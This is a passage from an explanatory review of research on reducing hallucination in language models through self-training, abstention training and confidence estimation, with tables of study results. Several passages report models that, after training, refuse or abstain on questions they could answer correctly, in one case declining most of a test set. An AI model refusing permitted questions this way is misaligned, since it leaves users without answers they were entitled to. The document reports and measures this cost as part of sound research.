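Training on half-known facts can also help a model recall facts it was not trained on. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown questions and then sorted all the questions again. About 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts and 3% of the Unknown ones had moved to a higher category. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 43% and 8%. This could help explain why Yeo's models improved on articles they had not trained on. But 21% of Qwen2's HighlyKnown facts and 14% of Llama 3's moved down. Some of this movement is due to chance, since one wrong answer out of ten greedy answers demotes a HighlyKnown fact, but Li and colleagues retested the untrained model and attribute a substantial part of the movement to training.

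A mixture of half-known and missing facts cannot explain all the results. Raising the threshold to 0.8 should have increased the share of missing facts and so the damage, but the win rate generally rose. The differences between models of different sizes are also hard to explain this way. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma3-1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts they tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. TinyLlama is about as small as Gemma3-1B and somewhat older, so most of the questions it got wrong probably concerned facts it lacked. Gekhman's results would suggest that TinyLlama was the model most at risk, yet it had the largest margin of wins over losses.

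Yeo's models may have avoided this harm because they learned few of the new facts. In Gekhman's experiment, the harm grew as the model learned the Unknown examples, which took many passes through the training data. Yeo's filtered runs made between two and ten passes, with a much lower learning rate than in the earlier SFT stage. The SFT stage also taught few new facts, because its training answers came from either the model's own memory or a passage in the prompt. If so, the benefit may have come mainly from better recall or more cautious answers.

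DPO may offer some protection, because its loss is derived from an objective that penalizes distance from the reference model, here the SFT model. That model has learned the format but has not yet been trained to give the grounded answers from memory, and Kaplan's frozen copy is at a similar stage. DPO's protection is probably weaker than that of Kaplan's penalty, which covers the probable alternatives at every position, on both known and unknown questions. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of two complete answers, and Yeo's filter removes the known questions.

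How much the objection matters therefore depends on whether the selected facts are missing or merely hard to recall. Even obscure facts are rarely missing from the largest models. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. Without thinking, however, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-read. For such a model, practice in recall seems relatively safe. But a stored fact can still count as Unknown in SliCK if the model never produces it, and Gekhman's experiment doesn't show whether learning to recall such a fact does as much harm as learning a new one.

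A model lacks facts from a company's internal documents and about events after its training data ends. Self-training would have to teach it these new facts, which is what Gekhman found harmful. Kaplan's penalty looks like the most promising safeguard, but it needs questions the model already answers reliably. Yeo's filter identifies candidates for these but discards them, about 3,400 in the case of the 7-billion-parameter model. Some would have answers that are consistent but wrong, so the candidates would need checking first. Those with correct answers could then help preserve the old facts while the model learned the new ones.

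## Teaching the model to say it does not know

Self-training can avoid the harm of learning new facts by teaching the model to reply "I don't know" or state low confidence on the questions that the detector flags. In the observatory example, the wavering model would train on "I'm not sure" instead of 1931. It would have no new fact to learn, and nobody would have to supply a document that contains the date.

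The training set needs questions the model should answer as well as flagged ones. A model trained only on "I don't know" will probably say it every time. Yeo's training set contains only flagged questions.

### Early versions

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, ten times. If all ten answers were correct, they used one of them as the training answer. Otherwise they used a fixed refusal.

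Before training, the model almost never refused. After SFT, it answered 28.6% of the test questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly, and it rightly refused 46.2%. It also refused the remaining 19.2%, which the original model had answered correctly ten times out of ten. Questions that the original model always answered correctly made up 45% of the test set, so the trained model refused about 43% of them. DPO, which used refusals as the rejected answers on known questions, raised correct answers to 39.3% but lowered justified refusals to 38.6%.

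In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict from the question alone whether the model knew the answer. Its best accuracy exceeded 85% for most of the models and settings they tried. The test was easier than real use because it excluded borderline questions. A question counted as known only if all five sampled answers scored in the top 35% for consistency, and as unknown only if all five scored in the bottom 35%.

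Their labelling tool, DreamCatcher, combines the probe's output with how much a model's answers agree with each other and how similar they are to a reference answer. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 81% of 200 examples. For training on questions the model sometimes got right, they ranked correct answers first, admissions of uncertainty second and hallucinations last. Both teams still needed the correct answers to build their training data.

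### Measuring a doubt signal

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, built the labels without correct answers. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how evenly the answers spread over the groups:

entropy = −Σ (n/10) log(n/10), summing over groups of n answers

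The result is 0 when all ten answers agree and about 2.3 when all ten differ. In the observatory example, where the model gave one date four times and two others three times each, it is about 1.09. If the result is above a threshold, the model is trained to answer "I don't know the answer." If it is below, the model is trained on its own usual answer. Tjandra and colleagues chose the threshold by testing the trained models on questions with known answers, so their method still used some labels.

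The usual measure of how well such a signal separates correct answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers that pass a confidence threshold against the share of wrong ones, as the threshold moves. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) defines AUROC more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

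Suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that assigned 99% to every correct answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, although its stated confidence would be badly misleading.

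### Log-probability in place of labels

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used a cheaper signal that requires only one answer per question. It is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the m tokens of its own greedy answer:

s = (1/m) Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, s is about −0.51, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.6. In six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, s had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86. An alternative, the energy signal, worked no better.

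The researchers computed s once for each of 700 training questions, before any training. They set the training answer to "I'm not sure." for the lowest-scoring questions and kept the model's own answer, right or wrong, for the rest. For comparison, they used correctness labels to train a second version of each model to abstain on the questions the model had answered incorrectly. A separate model, Gemma 2 27B, graded the answers to 700 new questions about different subjects.

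A model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions, so Asaria and colleagues adjusted how often the label-free version abstained until its coverage, the share of questions it answered, was close to that of the labelled version. The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong, excluding abstentions.

| Model | Untrained | Trained with labels | Trained on s | Coverage with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
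| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 38 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19 |

The confidence intervals for the two kinds of training overlap for every model. Asaria and colleagues describe this as a failure to detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that the methods are equally good. They trained each version once, and the low coverage leaves few answers to compare. Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 56 questions, so its error rate of 28.6% has a standard error of about 6 points. The label-free version also took its coverage from the labelled one, so a developer without labels would need another way to decide how often the model should abstain.

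Two controls suggest that the abstentions caused the improvement. Training the models on their own answers to every question left their error rates roughly unchanged. Giving extra weight to the answers on doubtful questions, instead of replacing them with "I'm not sure", didn't help either, though that test used only 250 questions.

Llama 3.1 8B gave far fewer correct answers after label-free training. When the untrained model answered all 700 test questions, it gave about 388 correct answers and 312 wrong ones. After training, it gave about 222 correct answers and 44 wrong ones, so it avoided about 268 errors but lost about 166 correct answers.

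The signal can't flag an answer that is wrong but confident, and that wrong answer is also kept as the training answer for its question. Asaria and colleagues report such answers on 36% of all questions. The models in the table answered at most about 7% of all questions wrongly, so the 36% can't describe them and presumably comes from a setting with much less abstention.

### Learning to state a percentage

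A stated percentage would let the reader decide whether to rely on an answer, while a refusal doesn't show how doubtful the model was. But small chat models tend to claim near-certainty about everything. When Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, for a percentage, it claimed near-certainty on 97.7% of questions. Its stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554 (chance is 0.5).

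Cacioli registered the training plan, including the stopping conditions, before collecting any evaluation data. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers to each question set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by that percentage. The plan limited training to the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model errors.

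This filter ruined the experiment. Almost all the remaining targets were high, so the model learned to fit them by reporting high confidence every time. AUROC fell to 0.509, and accuracy on 1,000 new questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the rules set in advance, the study should have stopped there.

In an exploratory second attempt, Cacioli put back the other 893 questions, most of which had a target of 5%, and AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 when the same percentages were shuffled among the questions, so the improvement did not come merely from learning the format.

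The trained model rated its confidence in almost every answer at either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%. The ratings separate good answers from bad ones fairly well, but they don't match how often the model was right. Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. It had fallen just as far with the filter in place, so the wrong training answers were probably not the main cause.

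| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| number of correct answers in ten samples | 0.999 |
| linear probe on the untrained model | 0.805 |
| stated confidence after unfiltered training | 0.774 |
| entropy of the first token's probabilities | 0.701 |
| stated confidence before training | 0.554 |

Cacioli describes the result as compressing a ten-sample signal into a single answer, with a loss of about 22.5%. But the comparison with the ten-sample signal's 0.999 is misleading, because that signal counts how many samples match the reference answer, so computing it requires already knowing the right answer. A detector that measured only agreement among the samples would do worse, because it would miss wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

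The comparison with first-token entropy, often called logit entropy, is more useful because that method also takes one pass and needs no reference answer at inference. The trained model did better than first-token entropy, though its training required reference answers. The probe did better still, so the model's activations contained more information about its errors than its stated confidence did. These results come from one model and one random seed, and the positive result came from a change made after the planned version failed.

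### What abstention costs

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly. The detector flags 25 of the wrong answers and 10 of the correct ones. The model gives the other 15 wrong answers with full confidence. A stricter threshold flags 20 more correct answers, but none of those 15.

The last three columns of the table give the total score if a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 0.2, 1 or 9 points.

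| The model… | Correct | Wrong | Share of answers wrong | Cost 0.2 | Cost 1 | Cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answers everything | 60 | 40 | 40% | 52 | 20 | −300 |
| abstains when flagged | 50 | 15 | 23% | 47 | 35 | −85 |
| abstains at the stricter threshold | 30 | 15 | 33% | 27 | 15 | −105 |
| never answers | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty for an error is small, the model should answer every question. If an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, the model scores best by abstaining on the flagged questions. At nine points per error, the confident mistakes alone outweigh all the correct answers, so the model would score higher by abstaining on every question. The stricter threshold is never the best choice, because it removes only correct answers.

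This happened when Terven and colleagues scored Qwen3-14B by a similar rule. On one of their two question sets, every method they tried did worse than never answering. On the other, TriviaQA, the model answered 20.2% of the questions when they used a simple confidence filter, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. A detector trained on 8,000 labelled examples raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852. With it, the model answered 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong.

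Training can also make a model refuse far too often when questions differ from those in training. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, applied the semantic-entropy method to Llama 3 8B. The share of questions the model answered correctly fell only from 48.8% to 45.9% on questions like those in training, but from 68.4% to 24.0% on TriviaQA. Their own method rewards the model for marking an answer "sure" if at least five of ten samples agree with it, and "unsure" otherwise. With this method, the model still answered 61.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but the method needs labels because it also rewards correct answers.

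A developer could skip the abstention training and withhold low-confidence answers after the model produces them. Asaria and colleagues mention using their signal this way, but they prefer a model that needs no external scorer and don't compare the two approaches.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for methods trained with labels. When both answered the same share of questions, a model trained by reinforcement learning to abstain made fewer errors than an untrained one with an external threshold, because its answers were better. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 85% for a threshold on semantic entropy.

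Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly and added a threshold for abstaining afterwards. With a probe as the detector, this method's error rate averaged 1.5 points lower than that of abstention training, but it was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The threshold is also easy to adjust, whereas changing the reward for abstaining and retraining barely changed how often the model answered.

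That suggests teaching the model the answers first and withholding doubtful ones afterwards, but the teaching can damage the signal used to decide which answers to withhold. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy training often made log-probability and semantic entropy much worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The probe degraded less because the researchers refitted it to the trained model, which again required labelled answers.

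## Whether the gain carries over to other subjects

Yeo and colleagues report that self-training reduced hallucination "across multiple subjects". That could mean four different things:

- The model gives better answers to new questions in the subjects it trained on.
- It also gives better answers in subjects it did not train on.
- The improvement appears in other kinds of test, such as long biographies or multiple-choice exams.
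- The model keeps the knowledge and skills it had before.

The experiment gives good evidence that the models answered better in the trained subjects and some evidence that they kept their old abilities. It does not show whether they became more truthful in other subjects, but studies of related methods have tested this.

### What the ten topics show

The training and test articles come from the same ten topics: geography, art, medicine, history, biology, science, musicians, actors, economics and astronomy. The questions are also similar in form, because GPT-3.5 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same prompt.

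Yeo and colleagues do not report results for individual topics, and they did not train a model with a topic left out. They list the restriction to ten topics from one source as a limitation. The overall average could hide large differences between topics. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's margin of 30.5 points could come from margins of 35 points in nine topics and −10 in the tenth.

Results by topic would not have settled the matter either, because each topic has only 20 test questions. If w is the share of wins, l the share of losses and n the number of questions, the standard error of the margin is

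√[(w + l − (w − l)²) / n]

The standard error of this model's margin is about 4.5 points with 200 questions and 14 points with 20. A topic that matched the overall average would have a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 59 points. Even if the true margin were the same in all ten topics, the best and worst would typically differ by about 44 points by chance.

A better test would be to train ten models, each with a different topic left out of both the SFT and DPO stages, and test each model on its omitted topic. Pooling the results would give 200 questions on untrained subjects, with roughly the same precision as the original test. Related topics should be left out together, since biology and astronomy overlap with science, and the articles on musicians and actors both cover performers.

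### Retention on general benchmarks

Yeo and colleagues also ran five public multiple-choice tests to check for forgetting. ARC has school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and in Winogrande, it picks what a pronoun refers to. TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions, and MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

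| Model | Training | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | SFT only | 30.2 | 59.5 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 26.2 | 41.9 |
| 1.1B | filtered DPO | 29.8 | 60.0 | 36.4 | 58.0 | 26.2 | 42.1 |
| 1.1B | unfiltered DPO | 27.6 | 57.4 | 33.0 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 39.9 |
| 7B | SFT only | 40.2 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 67.9 | 43.8 | 53.1 |
| 7B | filtered DPO | 40.4 | 73.5 | 40.2 | 68.4 | 43.8 | 53.3 |
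| 7B | unfiltered DPO | 38.4 | 71.2 | 37.2 | 66.1 | 41.9 | 50.9 |
| 13B | SFT only | 43.8 | 75.2 | 37.2 | 72.5 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| 13B | filtered DPO | 44.0 | 76.4 | 36.9 | 72.2 | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| 13B | unfiltered DPO | 42.9 | 74.3 | 34.9 | 71.0 | 51.1 | 54.9 |

Unfiltered training lowered all 15 scores, while filtered training left them close to those of the SFT models. This is good evidence that the filter helps a model keep its general abilities during DPO. The table doesn't show whether the SFT stage reduced those abilities, because it has no scores for the original pretrained models. TinyLlama's MMLU score also had little room to fall, since guessing among four options gives 25%.

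The table does not show that the models became more truthful in general. Filtered training raised each model's average score by 0.2 points, but in the two larger models this gain came entirely from HellaSwag, which tests common sense. MMLU scores did not change. Scores on TruthfulQA, the test closest to the method's aim, rose slightly in the smallest model and fell slightly in the other two.

The flat MMLU scores also don't rule out a wider gain. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on facts the model knew and one on facts it didn't. With early stopping, the version trained on known facts scored 9 and 4 points higher on two sets of factual questions outside the training data, but the gap almost disappeared on MMLU. This suggests that MMLU can miss a real difference in factual accuracy.

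### Training on one subject and testing on another

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) comes closest to a test on subjects left out of training. The researchers had small models write about people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms. They split the texts into claims, removed those that a probe on the model's activations classed as false, and fine-tuned each model on the rest. They then tested two of the models on the subjects left out of their fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of claims that were correct.

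| Model | Test subject | Untrained | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | biographies | 29.6 | 76.6 | 68.6 | 56.8 |
| Mistral 7B | plots | 13.6 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B | medical terms | 34.6 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | biographies | 31.6 | 65.9 | 55.2 | 49.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | plots | 47.4 | 53.2 | 59.2 | 46.4 |
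| Llama 2 7B | medical terms | 33.2 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 65.1 |

Training on a different subject helped in 11 of 12 cases. In those cases, it gave between 38% and 83% of the improvement that came from training on the test subject itself. The exception was Llama 2 trained on medical terms and tested on plots, which showed a small drop, well within the variation between runs.

The models also wrote much less. Before training, Mistral made about 63 claims per biography, of which roughly 19 were correct. After training on plots, it made about 14, of which roughly 9 were correct, and it declined 44.5% of the requests.

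To measure the effect of shorter training texts, the researchers also trained models on claims picked at random. This alone raised Mistral's score on biographies from 29.6% to 53.4%, about half the improvement from using the probe. They only trained and tested these control models on the same subject, but in 11 of the 12 cross-subject cases, the model trained with the probe beat the model trained on random claims from the test subject. So shorter texts probably don't explain all of the transfer.

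This is only partly self-labelling, because the models wrote the training texts but another model labelled the claims for the probes by checking them against reference documents. Each probe also worked only in the subject it was trained for, so the experiment tests whether the fine-tuned model transfers to other subjects, not whether the probes do.

Detectors that use a model's internal signals may transfer badly between subjects. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested detectors based on individual neurons in five models. Their average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject but only 0.563 in a different one, not much better than guessing. In some pairs of subjects, neurons that predicted hallucination in one predicted correct answers in the other. Yeo's contradiction check needs no training for each subject, which helps when rerunning the whole procedure on new documents, but its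 accuracy may still vary between subjects.

Better recall can carry over too. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, then tested it on biomedical ones. Rewarding only correct answers raised biomedical accuracy from 55.8% to 66.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions lowered it to 53.4%, so learning the question format does not explain the gain.

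The full method in *KARL* also rewards the model for abstaining when none of its sampled answers is correct. It cut wrong answers on the biomedical questions from 43.9% to 9.5%, while correct answers rose slightly to 57.7%. R-Tuning, an older method that decides before training which questions the model should decline, transferred poorly to the multiple-choice questions in the harder part of ARC. The model answered 81.7% of these questions correctly before training, but declined 87.8% of them afterwards. Both methods in *KARL* that improved biomedical accuracy compare answers with known correct ones, so their results are not a test of self-labelling.

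### More topics or more questions

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied which training questions help most with new topics. A topic here is usually the single person, place or thing a question asks about, which is much narrower than Yeo's "history" or "art". The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics, all from the same dataset.

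The model wrote several answers to each training question, and a separate model, ANAH-v2, marked each sentence as correct or incorrect. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences became the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest share became the rejected one. DPO then ignored incorrect sentences in chosen answers and correct sentences in rejected ones.

The share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, or to 68.4% without the mask. These scores came from ANAH-v2, the same outside source that supplied the training labels. The improvement was smaller on FActScore, from 19.4% to 25.6%. It carried over to biographies, a task outside the training set, where FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Incorrect claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

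The researchers then varied the number of topics and the number of questions about each.

| Training questions | Topics | Questions per topic | Correct sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 894 | 3 | 65.0 |
| 2,682 | 2,682 | 1 | 69.0 |
| 5,364 | 1,788 | 3 | 71.6 |
| 5,364 | 2,682 | 2 | 73.0 |
| 8,046 | 2,682 | 3 | 77.5 |

Spreading the same number of questions over more topics raised the score by 4 points with the smaller set and 1.5 points with the larger one, though the second difference is too small to mean much on 177 test questions. Gu and colleagues emphasize that the score rose faster when they added topics than when they added questions. That comparison is less informative because both series end at the same full set, so the one that starts lower has to rise faster.

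Yeo's training set has nearly six questions per article. If this result applies to self-written labels, a model trained on the same number of questions drawn from more articles would generalize better.

Training on topics closer to the test topics also helped more. Gu and colleagues split the training topics by their distance from the test topics in Llama's representations. Training on the nearer half gave a score of 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the farther half, while two random halves differed by only 0.6 points. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model hallucinates by confusing neighbouring topics, and that training on one topic separates it more clearly from its neighbours, which could explain why the nearer half did better. But the farther half still produced about four fifths of the nearer half's improvement, so much of the gain probably comes from something less specific, such as a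 more cautious style.

Gu and colleagues argue that the model's knowledge changed as well, because the original model did not catch up even when both were scored on the best of 256 sampled answers to each question. The trained model scored 94.1% and the original 81.0%. However, the score is the share of sentences that are correct, so a shorter answer can reach 100% more easily. In the main test, the trained model wrote about a quarter fewer sentences than the original.

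### General instructions and other kinds of test

Developers usually train a chatbot on a wide mixture of requests. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of factuality in this setting, trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 general instructions. A version of the model first judged which instructions called for facts. For those, the researchers replaced the human-written answers with ones from the pretrained model.

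Using self-written answers in SFT, instead of human answers throughout, raised FActScore from 44.7% to 49.5% on biographies and from 38.6% to 41.4% on a set of factual instructions, but made almost no difference on a third set. The pretrained model had scored 53.1% on biographies when given five examples, so the self-written answers reduced the damage from SFT but did not improve on the original model. Only the SFT stage of *FLAME* is a test of self-written labels, because its DPO stage picks factual pairs by checking claims against retrieved documents.

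The SFT result did not replicate in a newer, much smaller model. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to Qwen3-4B in *Stick to What You Know*. The share of supported claims fell from 36.0% to 34.0% on biographies and from 76.6% to 73.0% on a set of 500 varied entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

The paper's own method, Recall Rewrite, starts from human-written answers and removes what the model cannot recall. GPT-5-mini splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers every question twice. A claim stays if at least two of its questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the original answer without the other claims.

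After this training, 56.2% of the claims in biographies were supported, up from 36.0% with ordinary SFT. But the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 before. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and unsupported ones fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The biographies it did write still had about ten supported claims each, so most of the loss of information came from refusals. Becker and colleagues describe the result as a more conservative policy. The labels come from human answers and GPT-5-mini's judgements, so this is not self-labelling either.

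Success on one kind of test may not extend to another. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two Chinese-developed models with three earlier methods and tested them on seven benchmarks. The method closest to self-labelling, which uses a model's evaluations of its own answers, raised Qwen2-7B's score on TruthfulQA from 52.8% to 58.0%, but its training data included part of that benchmark. The model's accuracy on plain factual questions in Chinese fell from 56.3% to 53.3%.

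The researchers' own method compares a model's answers with reference answers, then pairs the correct ones with the incorrect ones. It improved both models on all seven benchmarks. But the training questions cover all 20 subject areas in the factual test, so the gain on that test does not show transfer to a new subject.

### Yeo's pairing in other studies

Three of these studies also tried pairs much like Yeo's, in which only the chosen answer was written with a document in view. The table compares the results with those from pairs in which the model wrote both answers without a document and an outside check was used to determine which was better. Each study measures accuracy differently, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

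| Study | Model | Before training | Document-grounded chosen answers | Both answers unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 39.1 | 23.5 | 41.6 |
| Gu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 39.4 | 77.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Baichuan1 | 48.2 | 18.2 | 58.3 |

In all three, training on document-grounded chosen answers made the model less accurate. Gu's model wrote more than twice as many sentences as the original, most of them false. It had apparently learned to give as much detail as a document would allow, without learning the facts. Zhang and colleagues think the chosen and rejected answers need to come from the same distribution, because otherwise DPO can exploit superficial differences between them. The document-grounded answers themselves were usable, since SFT on them alone raised accuracy to 55.6% in their experiment.

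Yeo's procedure may avoid this problem because its SFT stage teaches the model to answer both with and without a passage. This may make the two answers more alike in form, and Yeo and colleagues credit the stage with making training more stable. The questions are also narrower than a request for a biography, which gives the model fewer chances to add unsupported detail. The filter can't fully explain the difference, since the largest model did better without it at the standard threshold. No experiment has tested these differences separately, so a developer who applies the method to another model or subject should first check that document-grounded pairs help there.

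## How self-training can reinforce the model's own errors

Without a document or some other outside check, a model can judge its answers only by how often or how confidently it gives them. If its usual answer to a question is wrong, training on that answer makes the error more frequent. The training also makes the model contradict itself less, so a consistency score improves.

### A worked example

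Suppose the model in the observatory example is given no passage and answers 1931, the correct year, with probability 0.4 and 1928 with probability 0.6. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

A single sample is right 40% of the time. A majority vote over 11 samples is right only if at least six of them give 1931, and the probability of that is

Σ C(11, k) · 0.4ᵏ · 0.6¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25, summing over k from 6 to 11

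where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of 11. With 101 samples, the probability falls to about 2%. More samples identify the model's favourite answer more reliably, but here the favourite is wrong.

Training then strengthens the favourite. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect for reinforcement learning that gives the majority answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. The training maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, which is the kind of objective that DPO's loss comes from. The optimal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the majority answer starts with probability q, it ends with

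q′ = q·e^(1/β) / (q·e^(1/β) + 1 − q)

With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72. In the first round, the probability of 1928 rises from 0.60 to 1.63 / (1.63 + 0.40), or 0.80. The trained model then becomes the reference for the second round, which raises it to 2.18 / (2.18 + 0.20), or 0.92. The last column of the table gives the probability that two samples disagree, which is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct year. The factor of 2 is there because either sample could be the correct one.

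| Rounds of training | Probability of 1928 | Probability of 1931 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The disagreement score improves every round even as the model gets worse. A model that started at 0.6 for the correct year would improve to 0.80 and then 0.92 with the same disagreement scores, so the score doesn't show whether a model is getting better or worse.

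The table covers the case where each round uses enough samples for 1928 to win every vote. With 11 samples, 1931 would win the first vote a quarter of the time, and the model's probability of answering 1931 would then rise to 0.64. If 1931 lost, that probability would drop to 0.20 and 1931 would have about a 1% chance of winning the second vote, so the first vote largely determines the outcome.

The table also assumes that each round runs to its optimum and that the reference is then reset. Real training takes one small step at a time, which slows the process. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the probability of 1928 would level off at 0.80. He and colleagues prove that, with the reset, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1, provided the majority answer never changes and every step raises its probability.

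Both founding studies stopped after one round, so neither went through this loop. But even one round can make a model more consistent without improving its accuracy as much.

### Consistency improved more than correctness

Ferdinan and colleagues measured consistency and correctness separately. GPT-4o supplied the training answers for the "did not know" group, which made them better than a majority vote. For the "unsure" group, they used Mistral's original answer as the chosen answer and a single dash as the rejected one, so nearly a third of the pairs reinforced what the model already said.

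Mistral was trained with DPO for three passes, changing only a small set of added weights. Phi-3-mini was trained the same way on its own flagged questions. GPT-4o graded the answers before and after training.

| Measure | Mistral: before | Mistral: after | Phi-3-mini: before | Phi-3-mini: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hallucination score, h(x) | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| correctness, graded by GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
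| perplexity on Wikipedia text | 12.02 | 13.11 | 8.33 | 11.41 |

Mistral's hallucination score fell by more than half, and its correctness rose by 11 points. Phi-3-mini's hallucination score fell almost as far, but its correctness did not improve. The two models would seem to have improved by similar amounts if judged by h(x) alone.

This was also an easy test, because the models had just trained on the same questions, and GPT-4o provided both the reference answers and the grades. Ferdinan and colleagues attribute Phi-3-mini's flat result to the many questions it could already answer at least partly correctly, but its average of 0.39 left plenty of room to improve.

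Mistral's averages imply that at least 10% of the questions now have an answer that the detector would class as known but that is not fully correct. With h(x) averaging 0.30, at most 60% of the questions can score 0.5 or more, so the detector would class at least 40% as known. The average grade is also 0.30, so at most 30% of the answers can be fully correct. The true share of questions with such answers is probably well above 10%. Before training, the detector had flagged all of the questions. In a second cycle, it would skip the ones it now classes as known, and the model would get no further training on them.

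Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 9% in Mistral and 37% in Phi-3-mini. Ferdinan and colleagues consider both increases small and found no deterioration when they read Phi-3-mini's answers. A second version of the training kept the added weights in a separate module, switched them on only for suitable questions, and gave nearly the same results on the flagged questions.

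### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. A classifier treats two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers more uniform than the 1.0 used in the founding studies. For example, suppose a wrong one-token answer has a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1.0 and a single alternative has the other 10%. All 15 samples will repeat the error 21% of the time at 1.0 and 83% of the time at 0.5. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted would therefore not have been self-consistent at the higher temperature.

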